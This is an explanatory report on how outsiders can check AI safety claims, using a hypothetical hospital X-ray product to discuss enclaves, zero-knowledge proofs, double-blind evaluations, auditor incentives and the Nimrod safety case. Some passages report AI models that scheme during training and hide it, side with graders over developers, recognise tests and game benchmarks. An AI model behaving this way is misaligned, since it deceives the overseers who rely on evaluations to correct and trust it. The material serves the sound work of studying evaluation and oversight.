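Suppose the hospital uploads 400 urgent scans, 80 of them from portable machines. The signed result shows 11 misses, eight of them on portable scans. The overall miss rate is 2.75%, which does not support the 2% claim. The rate on portable scans is worse, at 10%. If the software's true miss rate on those scans were 2%, eight or more misses in 80 would happen less than once in 1,000 tests. The hospital learns this without seeing the weights or showing the company any scans.

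If the company installs its software on the hospital's computers, the hospital can run this test without an enclave. An enclave is more useful when the software runs on the company's servers, or when an assessor wants to test several companies' products on the same secret set of scans.

Both sides have to approve the scoring program because the hospital could use it to copy the product's weights into the result, and the company could use it to copy the test scans. Schnabl and colleagues limit the output to a single combined result and run the scoring code in a separate compartment, where it cannot alter the signed record.

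They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave that could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs such models, and they had to compress the model to fit it in memory. In the enclave it produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. They reported that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the ratio is about 48 by their own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU. The enclave score was lower mainly because of the compression and a shorter limit on the text the model could take in.

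### Records of how a model came about

A test score answers only one of the hospital's questions. Asokan describes two systems that also produce signed records of a model's history: Laminator (2025) for small models that sort inputs into categories, and PAL\*M (2026) for large language models. Applied to the X-ray software, the records might state that:

- the training data with fingerprint A contain 15% portable scans;
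- training on data A produced the model with fingerprint B;
- model B missed 11 of 400 scans in a test with fingerprint C;
- model B gave this result for this patient's scan.

Matching fingerprints link the records, so the hospital can learn what share of the scans used to train version 3.1 were portable without seeing any of them. An assessor who was simply given the company's files would have no such assurance that the model was trained on that data.

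The chain breaks easily. Companies usually crop, resize or clean images before training, which changes the fingerprint, so PAL\*M adds a signed record of that step. Large datasets also stay on a disk outside the enclave, where someone could swap files after the enclave has fingerprinted them. PAL\*M therefore fingerprints each item as it reads it and combines the results in a way that does not depend on the order. This protection made the record of a dataset's contents take 68% longer to produce, but the developer has to produce it only once per dataset.

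A computer cannot establish whether the radiologists who labelled the scans were competent. Asokan's design leaves facts like that to a trusted certifier, whose certificates go into the same bundle as the hardware records. The records also don't show what the company left out, so it could train a hundred models and present the history of only one.

### The first test of a company's private model

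*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The outsiders could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their test prompts. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content.

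OpenMined, a non-profit, makes the software that coordinated the 2026 tests. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, but with GPT-2, an old public model, and public test data. The 2026 tests were the first in which both sides had real secrets at stake.

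Both sides also had secret code, so neither could easily approve what would run. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the designers broke each program into small units and let the owner black out the sensitive parts. The blacked-out parts could call only functions on an approved list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then approve code it could not read, knowing that the code could not send AVERI's prompts out.

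The pilot did not fully achieve this. Outsiders could not inspect some of Google's own code or check it against the list, and AVERI accepted that. Google's services also signed and verified the hardware attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system that ran in the enclave. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, the company whose model it was testing. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the joint technical report, describes the protection as a cryptographic guarantee, which seems too strong given these gaps.

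The pilot was also a fairly easy case. Google had released the model more than a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family, and it fitted on one GPU. The next step is to use encrypted clusters of many GPUs, which larger models need. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned from the pilot that the method can work on a commercial model, but not how safe that model is.

Because both sides have to approve each run, the evaluator can count the attempts. Companies do make many attempts. MINT Research cites a 2025 paper that found Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Dual approval stops a company from hiding failed attempts on this test, though the company can still practise on similar tests of its own.

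### What the methods cost

| Method | Model | Size | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 | Small image classifier | 19,800 parameters | 3.1 seconds per output | South and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 | Image generator | 1.07 million parameters | 142 seconds per output | South and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 2024 | Small language model | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | South and colleagues |
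| Enclave without GPU, 2025 (Laminator) | Small classifiers | Varies | At most 0.35% extra time for a test score | Asokan |
| Enclave without GPU, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 8 billion parameters | About 110 times slower than a GPU and 48 times the cost | Schnabl and colleagues |
| Enclave with GPU, 2026 (PAL\*M) | Three language models | About 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1% to 10% extra time for a test score | Asokan |
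| Enclave with GPU, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Undisclosed | Under 5% extra computing, based on NVIDIA's measurements | MINT Research |

The rows measure different things. Asokan's percentages are the extra time needed to produce each signed record, while Schnabl and colleagues compare their whole set-up with an ordinary GPU. The 5% for Gemini comes from NVIDIA's general tests of its chips, not from the pilot.

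Proving is still far slower than testing in an enclave. An enclave with a suitable GPU can test a model with billions of parameters at close to normal speed, whereas South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a model a small fraction of that size. But the hospital could check the proof for that token in less than three seconds, and the proof for an output from the small image classifier in a few hundredths of a second.

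According to the technical report, most of the cost of the Gemini pilot came from legal agreements and code review rather than computing. A hospital could not easily afford that for every product it buys, so an assessor would probably have to set up the arrangement once and use it for many clients.

### What outsiders can learn from queries

Enclaves and proofs control who sees what, but the parties still have to agree on what to examine. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that outsiders who test general-purpose models can usually only send inputs and read the outputs. With more access, they can answer different questions:

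| Access | What an outsider can learn | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | How the system responds to chosen inputs | Miss rate for each type of scanner |
| The model's scores | How close an output was to going the other way | Urgent scans that the software only just flagged |
| Weights and internal activity | What an output depends on, and whether further training brings out a hidden ability | Whether the software reacts to a mark that portable machines print on the image |
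| Training data and earlier versions | What the model learned from, and when a behaviour appeared | Whether test patients were in the training data |
| Records of decisions | How the developer dealt with problems | Why the engineer removed the blurred scans |

A large, realistic set of queries is enough to support a claim about how often something happens, such as the 2% claim. It is much weaker evidence that something never happens, because a new prompt might get past a language model's refusals where a thousand others failed. An outsider who can train the model further may be able to remove its refusals and see what it can do.

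Queries can also reveal more than the developer intends. In the tiny model above, the scan with the numbers 3 and 1 scored 11. If a second scan with the numbers 1 and 1 scores 7, anyone can solve the two equations and find that the weights are 2 and 5. Nobody can solve for the weights of a large model this easily, but a competitor can collect its outputs and train an imitation. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their enclave does not stop users from extracting information about a model through prompts. A developer worried about this has to limit the number and detail of the outputs it releases.

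For some risks, even full access to the finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that a model might begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before release. In a July 2026 paper that MINT Research describes, Apollo examined several stages of an OpenAI model that had no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, while an earlier version did so 40% of the time. This single scenario shows that behaviour can change a great deal during training, which someone who tests only the last version would not see.

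Apollo wants outsiders to have three kinds of access: to intermediate versions of the model, to the training data and the model's attempts at training tasks, and to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. An enclave could help with the first two by running an assessor's tools on hidden files and releasing only the agreed results. But it suits planned tests better than open-ended investigation, because an investigator who finds something odd will want to ask a question nobody foresaw, and both sides would have to approve new code before the enclave could run it.

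### Is the tested model the one in use?

The company might test version 3.1 and then run something else, because it switched to a smaller model to save money or updated the software and forgot to repeat the test. South and colleagues compare deliberate substitution to the Volkswagen scandal. They imagine a company that trains a model for safety, reports the results and then serves the version without that training.

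In the enclave design, the hospital's software also runs in an enclave, which compares the loaded model's fingerprint with the one in the signed test record and stops if they differ. Each result comes with a signed record that links it to the test. This works as long as the company runs the product in enclaves, which it has to pay for every day and not just for one test.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the hospital can instead challenge individual results, and the company has to prove that the committed model gives the same output for each challenged scan. Suppose the company has secretly switched to a model that gives a different result on 5% of scans. If the hospital challenges 59 scans at random, it has a 95% chance of including at least one whose result the company cannot prove. At nine hours each, the 59 proofs would take about three weeks of computing. The company will still pass if the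 substitute gives the same result as the committed model on every challenged scan, because the proofs show that the committed model could have produced those results, not that it did.

A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the urgency setting or the hospital's own equipment. The signed record should therefore cover the settings and the rest of the software, and the hospital has to monitor its scanners and archive.

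Compression raises a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer test a compressed model and use the full one, with a signed record showing that the compressed model came from it. They treat the test as a valid approximation of testing the full model. But the record does not show that the two models behave the same way, and the full and compressed versions of Llama got noticeably different scores.

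Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes a way for the public to check these things. Audrey Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models, and outsiders cannot tell. The proposal, from August 2026, has three steps:

1. The developer includes a fingerprint in the name of every version it puts into use, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
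2. The developer runs its published safety tests in an enclave, which keeps a complete, unalterable record of them.
3. The developer places a copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when it will become public, for example once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then repeat the tests and compare the results. Until that point, zero-knowledge proofs can show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

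The escrow is the most useful addition. A fingerprint in a name proves nothing by itself, since a dishonest company could print the right fingerprint and run the wrong model. But if users keep their prompts and answers, they can rerun the prompts after the release and compare the answers to find out if the company lied. That risk would give a company a reason to be honest from the start.

However, the exposure would come late, possibly after the harm. The release date in Tang's example also depends on when the model stops being unusually dangerous, while a company may want to protect its commercial secrets for longer. The X-ray company is unlikely to agree to publish its weights, but it might leave them with an escrow agent who releases them only to a court or an assessor after a serious incident. Chaki and colleagues suggest something similar for disputes. The signed verdict includes a fingerprint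 of the source code, so the supplier has to produce the original rather than a disguised version. Tang's proposal is a short outline, and nobody has yet tried it as a whole, although each part has a working prototype.

### Faulty hardware and poor tests

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of published attack on enclaves, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing, active interference with a running enclave, and ways of giving the processor false information about where its data sit in memory. The signed record identifies the firmware and the program, so a client can reject records from versions with known faults. This protects later tests but cannot recover weights or scans that have already leaked.

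Running the same test on enclaves from two manufacturers gives the hospital a more reliable result but makes both sides' secrets less safe. Suppose each enclave has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. An attacker who wants to fake the result has to break both, which is possible only 0.25% of the time. An attacker who wants to steal the weights or the scans has to break only one, which is possible almost 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a single enclave. The main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs, for a client who can afford them, is that they do not depend on special hardware.

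Even with perfect hardware, a signed result is only as reliable as the test. If the hospital's labels are wrong, the enclave will sign the wrong count. South and colleagues point out that a company can also train a model to do well on a known type of test and then serve that same model. An enclave hides the prompts from the company but not from the model, so a general-purpose model may still recognise a test.

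People agree on what to measure for the X-ray software, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that they don't for the risk that humans lose control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and it is hard to tell whether a model scores well only because training taught it to game the benchmarks. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing safety claims is premature. An enclave could confirm that a model passed such a benchmark, but an outside assessor, or a regulator who receives the evidence in confidence, would still have to read the underlying evidence and decide whether passing means anything.

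## Experiments on reviewers and auditors

The hospital needs an assessor who notices the flaws in the X-ray company's argument and reports them honestly, even if the company pays the fee. Few experiments have tested whether reviewers notice flaws, but a large randomised trial in India tested whether auditors report honestly.

### Do reviewers notice flaws?

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported that two of them had separately read three real safety cases and marked every piece of faulty reasoning they found. One case concerned a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, and its diagram filled nine pages. One reviewer marked 15 faults and the other marked 18, but they had only four in common. The overlap was small partly because one reviewer stopped marking a fault that kept recurring. But of the 13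 faults of other types that they found between them, none was marked by both.

A typical fault was in the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four supporting statements were only claims that somebody had specified some part of the training. The X-ray company would make the same mistake if it supported its 2% claim with a document describing its testing procedure.

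In a second case, about running Europe's airspace as a single system, one reviewer marked ten faults and the other eight, with four in common. Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The same method gives an estimate of 10 × 8 / 4, or 20 faults, of which the two reviewers together found 14. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes every fault is equally easy to spot, and some are more obvious to everyone. Both reviewers noticed that the argument covered each region separately and ignored aircraft crossing between regions.

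The third case, for a radioactive waste store, seemed much better. One reviewer marked three faults, one of which they later agreed was sound reasoning, and the other marked none.

This was not a controlled experiment, because the reviewers wanted to collect faults rather than compare themselves, and nobody knew how many faults there were. Still, a hospital that hires one assessor should expect that a second would find faults the first missed.

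A computer could check some of the reasoning, but probably not the parts that go wrong most often. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers that proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic and found no substantial evidence in any of them that this helps. A proof checker can detect errors of form, such as a claim that supports itself, but not errors of meaning. From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, it will accept the conclusion that the Desert Bank is next to a river. None of the types of fault that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly an error of form. How often human reviewers miss errors of form "remains unknown", according to Graydon.

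### Diagrams, text and scores

Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 17 had used a structured notation such as GSN, and many said it helped them organise information. Four had complaints, including one who said that the notation's details distract from the premises and the reasoning. These are opinions about convenience, and practitioners might like using a diagram even if it hides flaws in the argument.

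The closest experiments on reading come from computer security, where engineers also choose between diagrams and text. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi reported experiments in which master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) added notes about risk to diagrams of possible attacks, using symbols for one group and text for another. Both groups understood the notes equally well, but the group with symbols took 23% less time per task.

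These results are hard to apply to safety cases because the participants had to understand what the author meant, while a reviewer also has to notice what the author left out. For example, a reader could find the test report for version 3.1 in either a diagram or a table without wondering how many of the scans came from portable machines.

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, tested a scoring method with 31 master's students. Graydon and Holloway counted this experiment among the best evidence for such methods. After a two-hour lecture, each student read five short arguments. For each argument, the students received ten different sets of ratings for the supporting statements and rated the conclusion each time. They chose one of four verdicts, from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and one of six levels of confidence. They also repeated ten of their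 50 ratings.

When students answered a question again, their answer typically differed from their earlier one by about one level of confidence. Cyra and Górski's formula predicted the students' ratings about as well as the students' own earlier answers did. However, Cyra and Górski had fitted the formula to the same answers. They also used only 24 of the questionnaires and excluded students who cheated, left gaps or gave answers that seemed unreasonable, which makes the remaining answers look more consistent.

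The experiment shows that a formula can imitate how people combine ratings. It did not test whether the ratings were right, because the students were given ratings of the evidence and had no flaws to find. It also suggests that any score built from such judgements has limited precision. If the same person moves from "high" to "very high" confidence on identical information, the difference between a case scoring 84% and one scoring 86% should not matter to a hospital.

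None of these studies planted known flaws in a safety case and counted how many the reviewers found. Researchers could do this by taking a realistic case, such as the one for the X-ray software, and planting ten flaws in it, such as too few portable scans, a test of the wrong version, or a subclaim with no evidence. They would randomly assign working assessors to review the case as either a diagram or text, with the same content and time limit. They would count the flaws each assessor found and the false alarms each raised, because an assessor who objected to everything would find every flaw.

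Graydon proposes similar experiments on formal logic. In one, some volunteers would look only for errors of meaning and others would also look for errors of form, to measure the extra time and the number of errors missed. Another would test how well managers and mechanical engineers, who may never have studied logic, can read arguments written in it.

The main difficulty would be recruiting enough participants. Suppose assessors find five of the ten flaws on average, with a standard deviation of two. If diagrams helped them find one more, researchers would need about 63 assessors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cyra and Górski had between six and ten usable questionnaires per group.

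### Language models that look for defeaters

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes and suggest reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, but it is difficult to decide which ones are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied 171 defeaters that a model wrote for an earlier experiment in 2024. Some concerned a car's adaptive cruise control, and the rest concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where in the argument it was, and why it mattered.

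The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for scores on why the flaws in the cruise control case mattered. The experts gave the same score to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%, when chance alone would have given 57%. One expert gave less than full marks to 20 defeaters and the other to 25. Their totals imply that at most seven defeaters were marked down by both, which is about what we would expect if each expert had chosen at random.

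Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score defeaters, using the ones whose ratings the experts had agreed on. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means a perfect match with the human ratings. This could save time, but it shows only that the program can reproduce the experts' ratings. If both experts rated a wrong defeater highly, the program would learn to do the same.

The model that wrote these defeaters is at least two years old, so the study is weak evidence about what current models can do. The experts' disagreement matters more, because it would be just as much of a problem when judging a better model's suggestions.

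Some of the suggestions may also not really be defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues mention Graydon's objection that researchers have started to use the word for ordinary hazards and failures, which are different from flaws in reasoning. For example, one defeater suggested for the collider was that the system depended entirely on one set of sensors. Engineers should know about that, but a normal safety analysis should already have found it.

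*LLMs as Judges* tests language models on the wider job of reviewing a case. The researchers converted published GSN diagrams into text and asked models to rate each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), list its problems and suggest corrections. The models used four criteria from the GSN standard, ordered from easy to hard: whether the reviewer can follow the argument, whether it obeys the rules of the notation, whether its wording is clear and complete, and whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. A hospital mostly needs help with the last. Simple software could find a loop in the X-ray company's diagram, but a reviewer needs to know something about hospitals to ask about portable scanners.

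In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific evidence behind these uses and concluded that a definitive answer would need more research. Models have improved considerably since then, so the first step should be to test current models on a safety case with planted flaws. That would be much cheaper than recruiting 126 assessors.

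A company could also misuse a model that writes defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reason for each defeater, how serious it would be, and, if it was dismissed, why. Without such a record, the X-ray company could generate 200 easy doubts, answer them all, and present its case as thoroughly tested.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

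An assessor who spots every flaw helps the hospital only if they report them. The best evidence on whether auditors do so comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants had been required to have a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and reported to the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000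 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
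| Repeat measurements | Almost none | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the repeats |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise repeat measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of particle readings as over the limit, compared with 59% of the repeat measurements.

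Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one, where the plant could not choose or pay them and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The average fall also partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the old system.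 Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The trial cannot show which reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt higher pay would have done much on its own, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and carried on as before.

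Duflo and colleagues cite some similar evidence from finance, a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in all markets for outside audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

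### How far the trial applies to AI

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own assessor creates the same incentive as the plants did, because an assessor with a reputation for leniency is more likely to be hired again. So a client should ask who chose the assessor, who paid, and whether anyone will repeat any of the work.

Repeating an assessor's work is harder in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney, usually within two weeks, and take the same pollution reading. No one can measure a safety case's top claim, that the system is safe enough, in this way. But much of the evidence for that claim is more like a pollution reading, and a second assessor could recheck a random sample of it.

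| Evidence | How to recheck it | What the recheck could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on a stored set of scans | Run the same version on the same scans | Wrong labels, or scans unlike the hospital's |
| Radiologists' labels | Ask another radiologist to label a random tenth of the scans | Scans that fool both radiologists |
| Logs of how staff use the software | Compare random days with the hospital's own records | Anything that neither system records |
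| Search for test patients in the training data | Repeat the search for a random sample of patients | Training data the company never handed over |
| A language model's refusal rate | Repeat a random sample of prompts several times | Prompts that nobody tried |
| Judgement that the list of hazards is complete | Ask a second expert | Whether either expert is right |

The recheck should use the same scans where possible. If the assessor reports six misses in 400 urgent scans and a rerun on those scans finds 11, somebody has made a mistake or lied. If the rerun uses 400 new scans, the difference may be luck, because software with a true miss rate of 2% will usually miss between three and 14. The company therefore has to keep the old software and scans. A language model can give a different answer to the same prompt each time, so the second assessor of one has to compare rates.

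The number of separate results also matters. If each result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. The trial's auditors filed thousands of readings. An AI assessor may give a single verdict on a whole system, in which case a 20% recheck rate leaves an 80% chance that nobody rechecks it. Clients can raise the chance of a recheck by asking for the individual results behind the verdict.

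Paying assessors for accuracy works only where their answers can be checked against a true value. An assessor of the X-ray software could earn a bonus for reporting a miss rate that matches the rerun. A judgement about hazards can only be compared with another expert's opinion, and the two experts who scored the cruise control defeaters agreed no more often than chance about why the defeaters mattered. A bonus for agreement would have depended mostly on luck, and it might lead assessors to guess what their colleagues would say.

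Some of the reforms need a market with many buyers and auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were available to several hundred plants. A group of hospitals could copy the reforms for X-ray software by charging every supplier the same fee, assigning the assessors itself and paying a second assessor to rerun a fifth of the tests. But there are few frontier AI companies, and an assessor may need months to understand one company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a lot about each client. Longer assignments would also give the assessor more time to grow close to the company, so rechecks by someone else would matter more.

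Gujarat's regulator also had real power, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the trial filed no audit report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were less likely to file. If an audit is voluntary, an AI developer with a bad result can also withhold the report, so a client should treat a missing report as a reason for doubt.

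Someone who collects many audits can also look for results that bunch just under a limit. If the limit is 2% and 40 suppliers of X-ray software all report miss rates between 1.5% and 2%, either their products are very similar or some of the figures are wrong. The plants' figures could have had an innocent explanation, such as owners cleaning up just enough to comply, and repeat measurements were needed to rule that out.

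## Case reports from aircraft, medical devices and self-driving cars

A reviewer can also fail by not reading the case. The independent adviser on the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft approved the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. About 18 months after the case was finished, one of the aircraft caught fire in flight.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a reconnaissance mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes how the crew received a fire warning within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air. Six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach.

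The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft, seeped in again through joints and reached a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The danger came from having the valve and the duct so close together, and a test of either part alone would have found nothing wrong because both were working as designed.

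The hazard built up over 20 years. The manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that drew hot air through it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2005. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

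The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists several things that the safety case got wrong:

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The area around the duct had equipment to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| Hot air flowed through the duct only when the engines were starting | Hot air flowed through it routinely during flight |
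| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight in 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of this table. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The full version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site.

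The case missed the overflow route, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and get back into the fuselage. But it did list the risk of fire from the duct, as hazard H73. According to the Review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE never assessed H73 properly. It left 40% of all hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with H73 in both groups, and deliberately did not disclose how many there were at the handover meetings. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable".

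Haddon-Cave blames much of this on a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this thought they were only writing down what everyone already knew, so they had little reason to compare the leak rate with the repair records or worry about an unfinished entry. In November 2004, while they were still working on the case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which according to the Review should have been a "wake up call".

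The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The aircraft had permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time, and it flew much more intensively from the late 1990s, as its parts aged. The X-ray company would make the same mistake if it relied on ten years of good results from fixed scanners after hospitals started using portable ones.

The independent adviser was QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. Nobody at QinetiQ had read the reports, so its signature gave the ministry almost no information. A hospital that receives a signed attestation should therefore ask which documents the assessor read and how many hazards were still open when the assessor signed.

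Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to stop outsourcing safety cases and to give front-line staff a major role in writing them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. In his 2017 speech he warned that large GSN diagrams can give a false sense of security, but he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

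### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the problem is in the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, and argues that anyone who has to write one is prone to confirmation bias. In a message to other safety engineers, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same bias and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case without this bias.

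Leveson also objects that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might put forward. She describes a European regulator who accepted risk calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer. She also points out that most details of an aircraft's design are proprietary, so the public and independent experts cannot evaluate a safety case based on them.

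Reviewing safety cases also takes many people. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, or roughly one installation per person, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or roughly 58 per person. Leveson expected American regulators to end up providing no adequate oversight. She had also noticed that some companies promoting safety cases in the United States wanted to escape existing rules.

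In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, the offshore safety official Peter Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that confirmation bias matters and relies on the regulator's challenge to counter it. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also objects to her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because she gave no source and the North Sea figures do not seem to support it.

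The Nimrod case shows how much this reply depends on the challenger, because the ministry had an independent adviser who did not do the work. The other main reply, the active search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0, might have helped, since a mechanic would be likely to raise a doubt such as "the duct is hot in flight". But the same team could still have recorded that doubt and rated it "tolerable".

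Some engineers doubt that safety cases make people more biased than other methods do. Ladkin (2014), replying on the same mailing list, asked why engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. According to another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and assessors approach both the same way. These are personal observations, but they make it less likely that the format alone explains what went wrong with the Nimrod.

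### Airliner software

Leveson's best evidence for prescriptive rules is civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry. Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could cause. They have to meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at Level D, where the effects would be minor.

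The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping, and for some of them a second person has to check the work. One Level A objective requires tests to show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the pilot has selected it and the wheels are on the ground. One test with both conditions true and another with both false would not be enough.

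The experts who wrote the standard judged that meeting its 71 objectives makes software safe enough, so the developer does not have to argue this. Fixed objectives make an assessor's job easier and more consistent, because different assessors can look for the same records. But the standard leaves out most of the reasoning behind the objectives, so the developer of a new kind of software cannot tell which ones still matter. For example, running every line of a neural network's code is easy and shows almost nothing about whether the network can recognise a collapsed lung.

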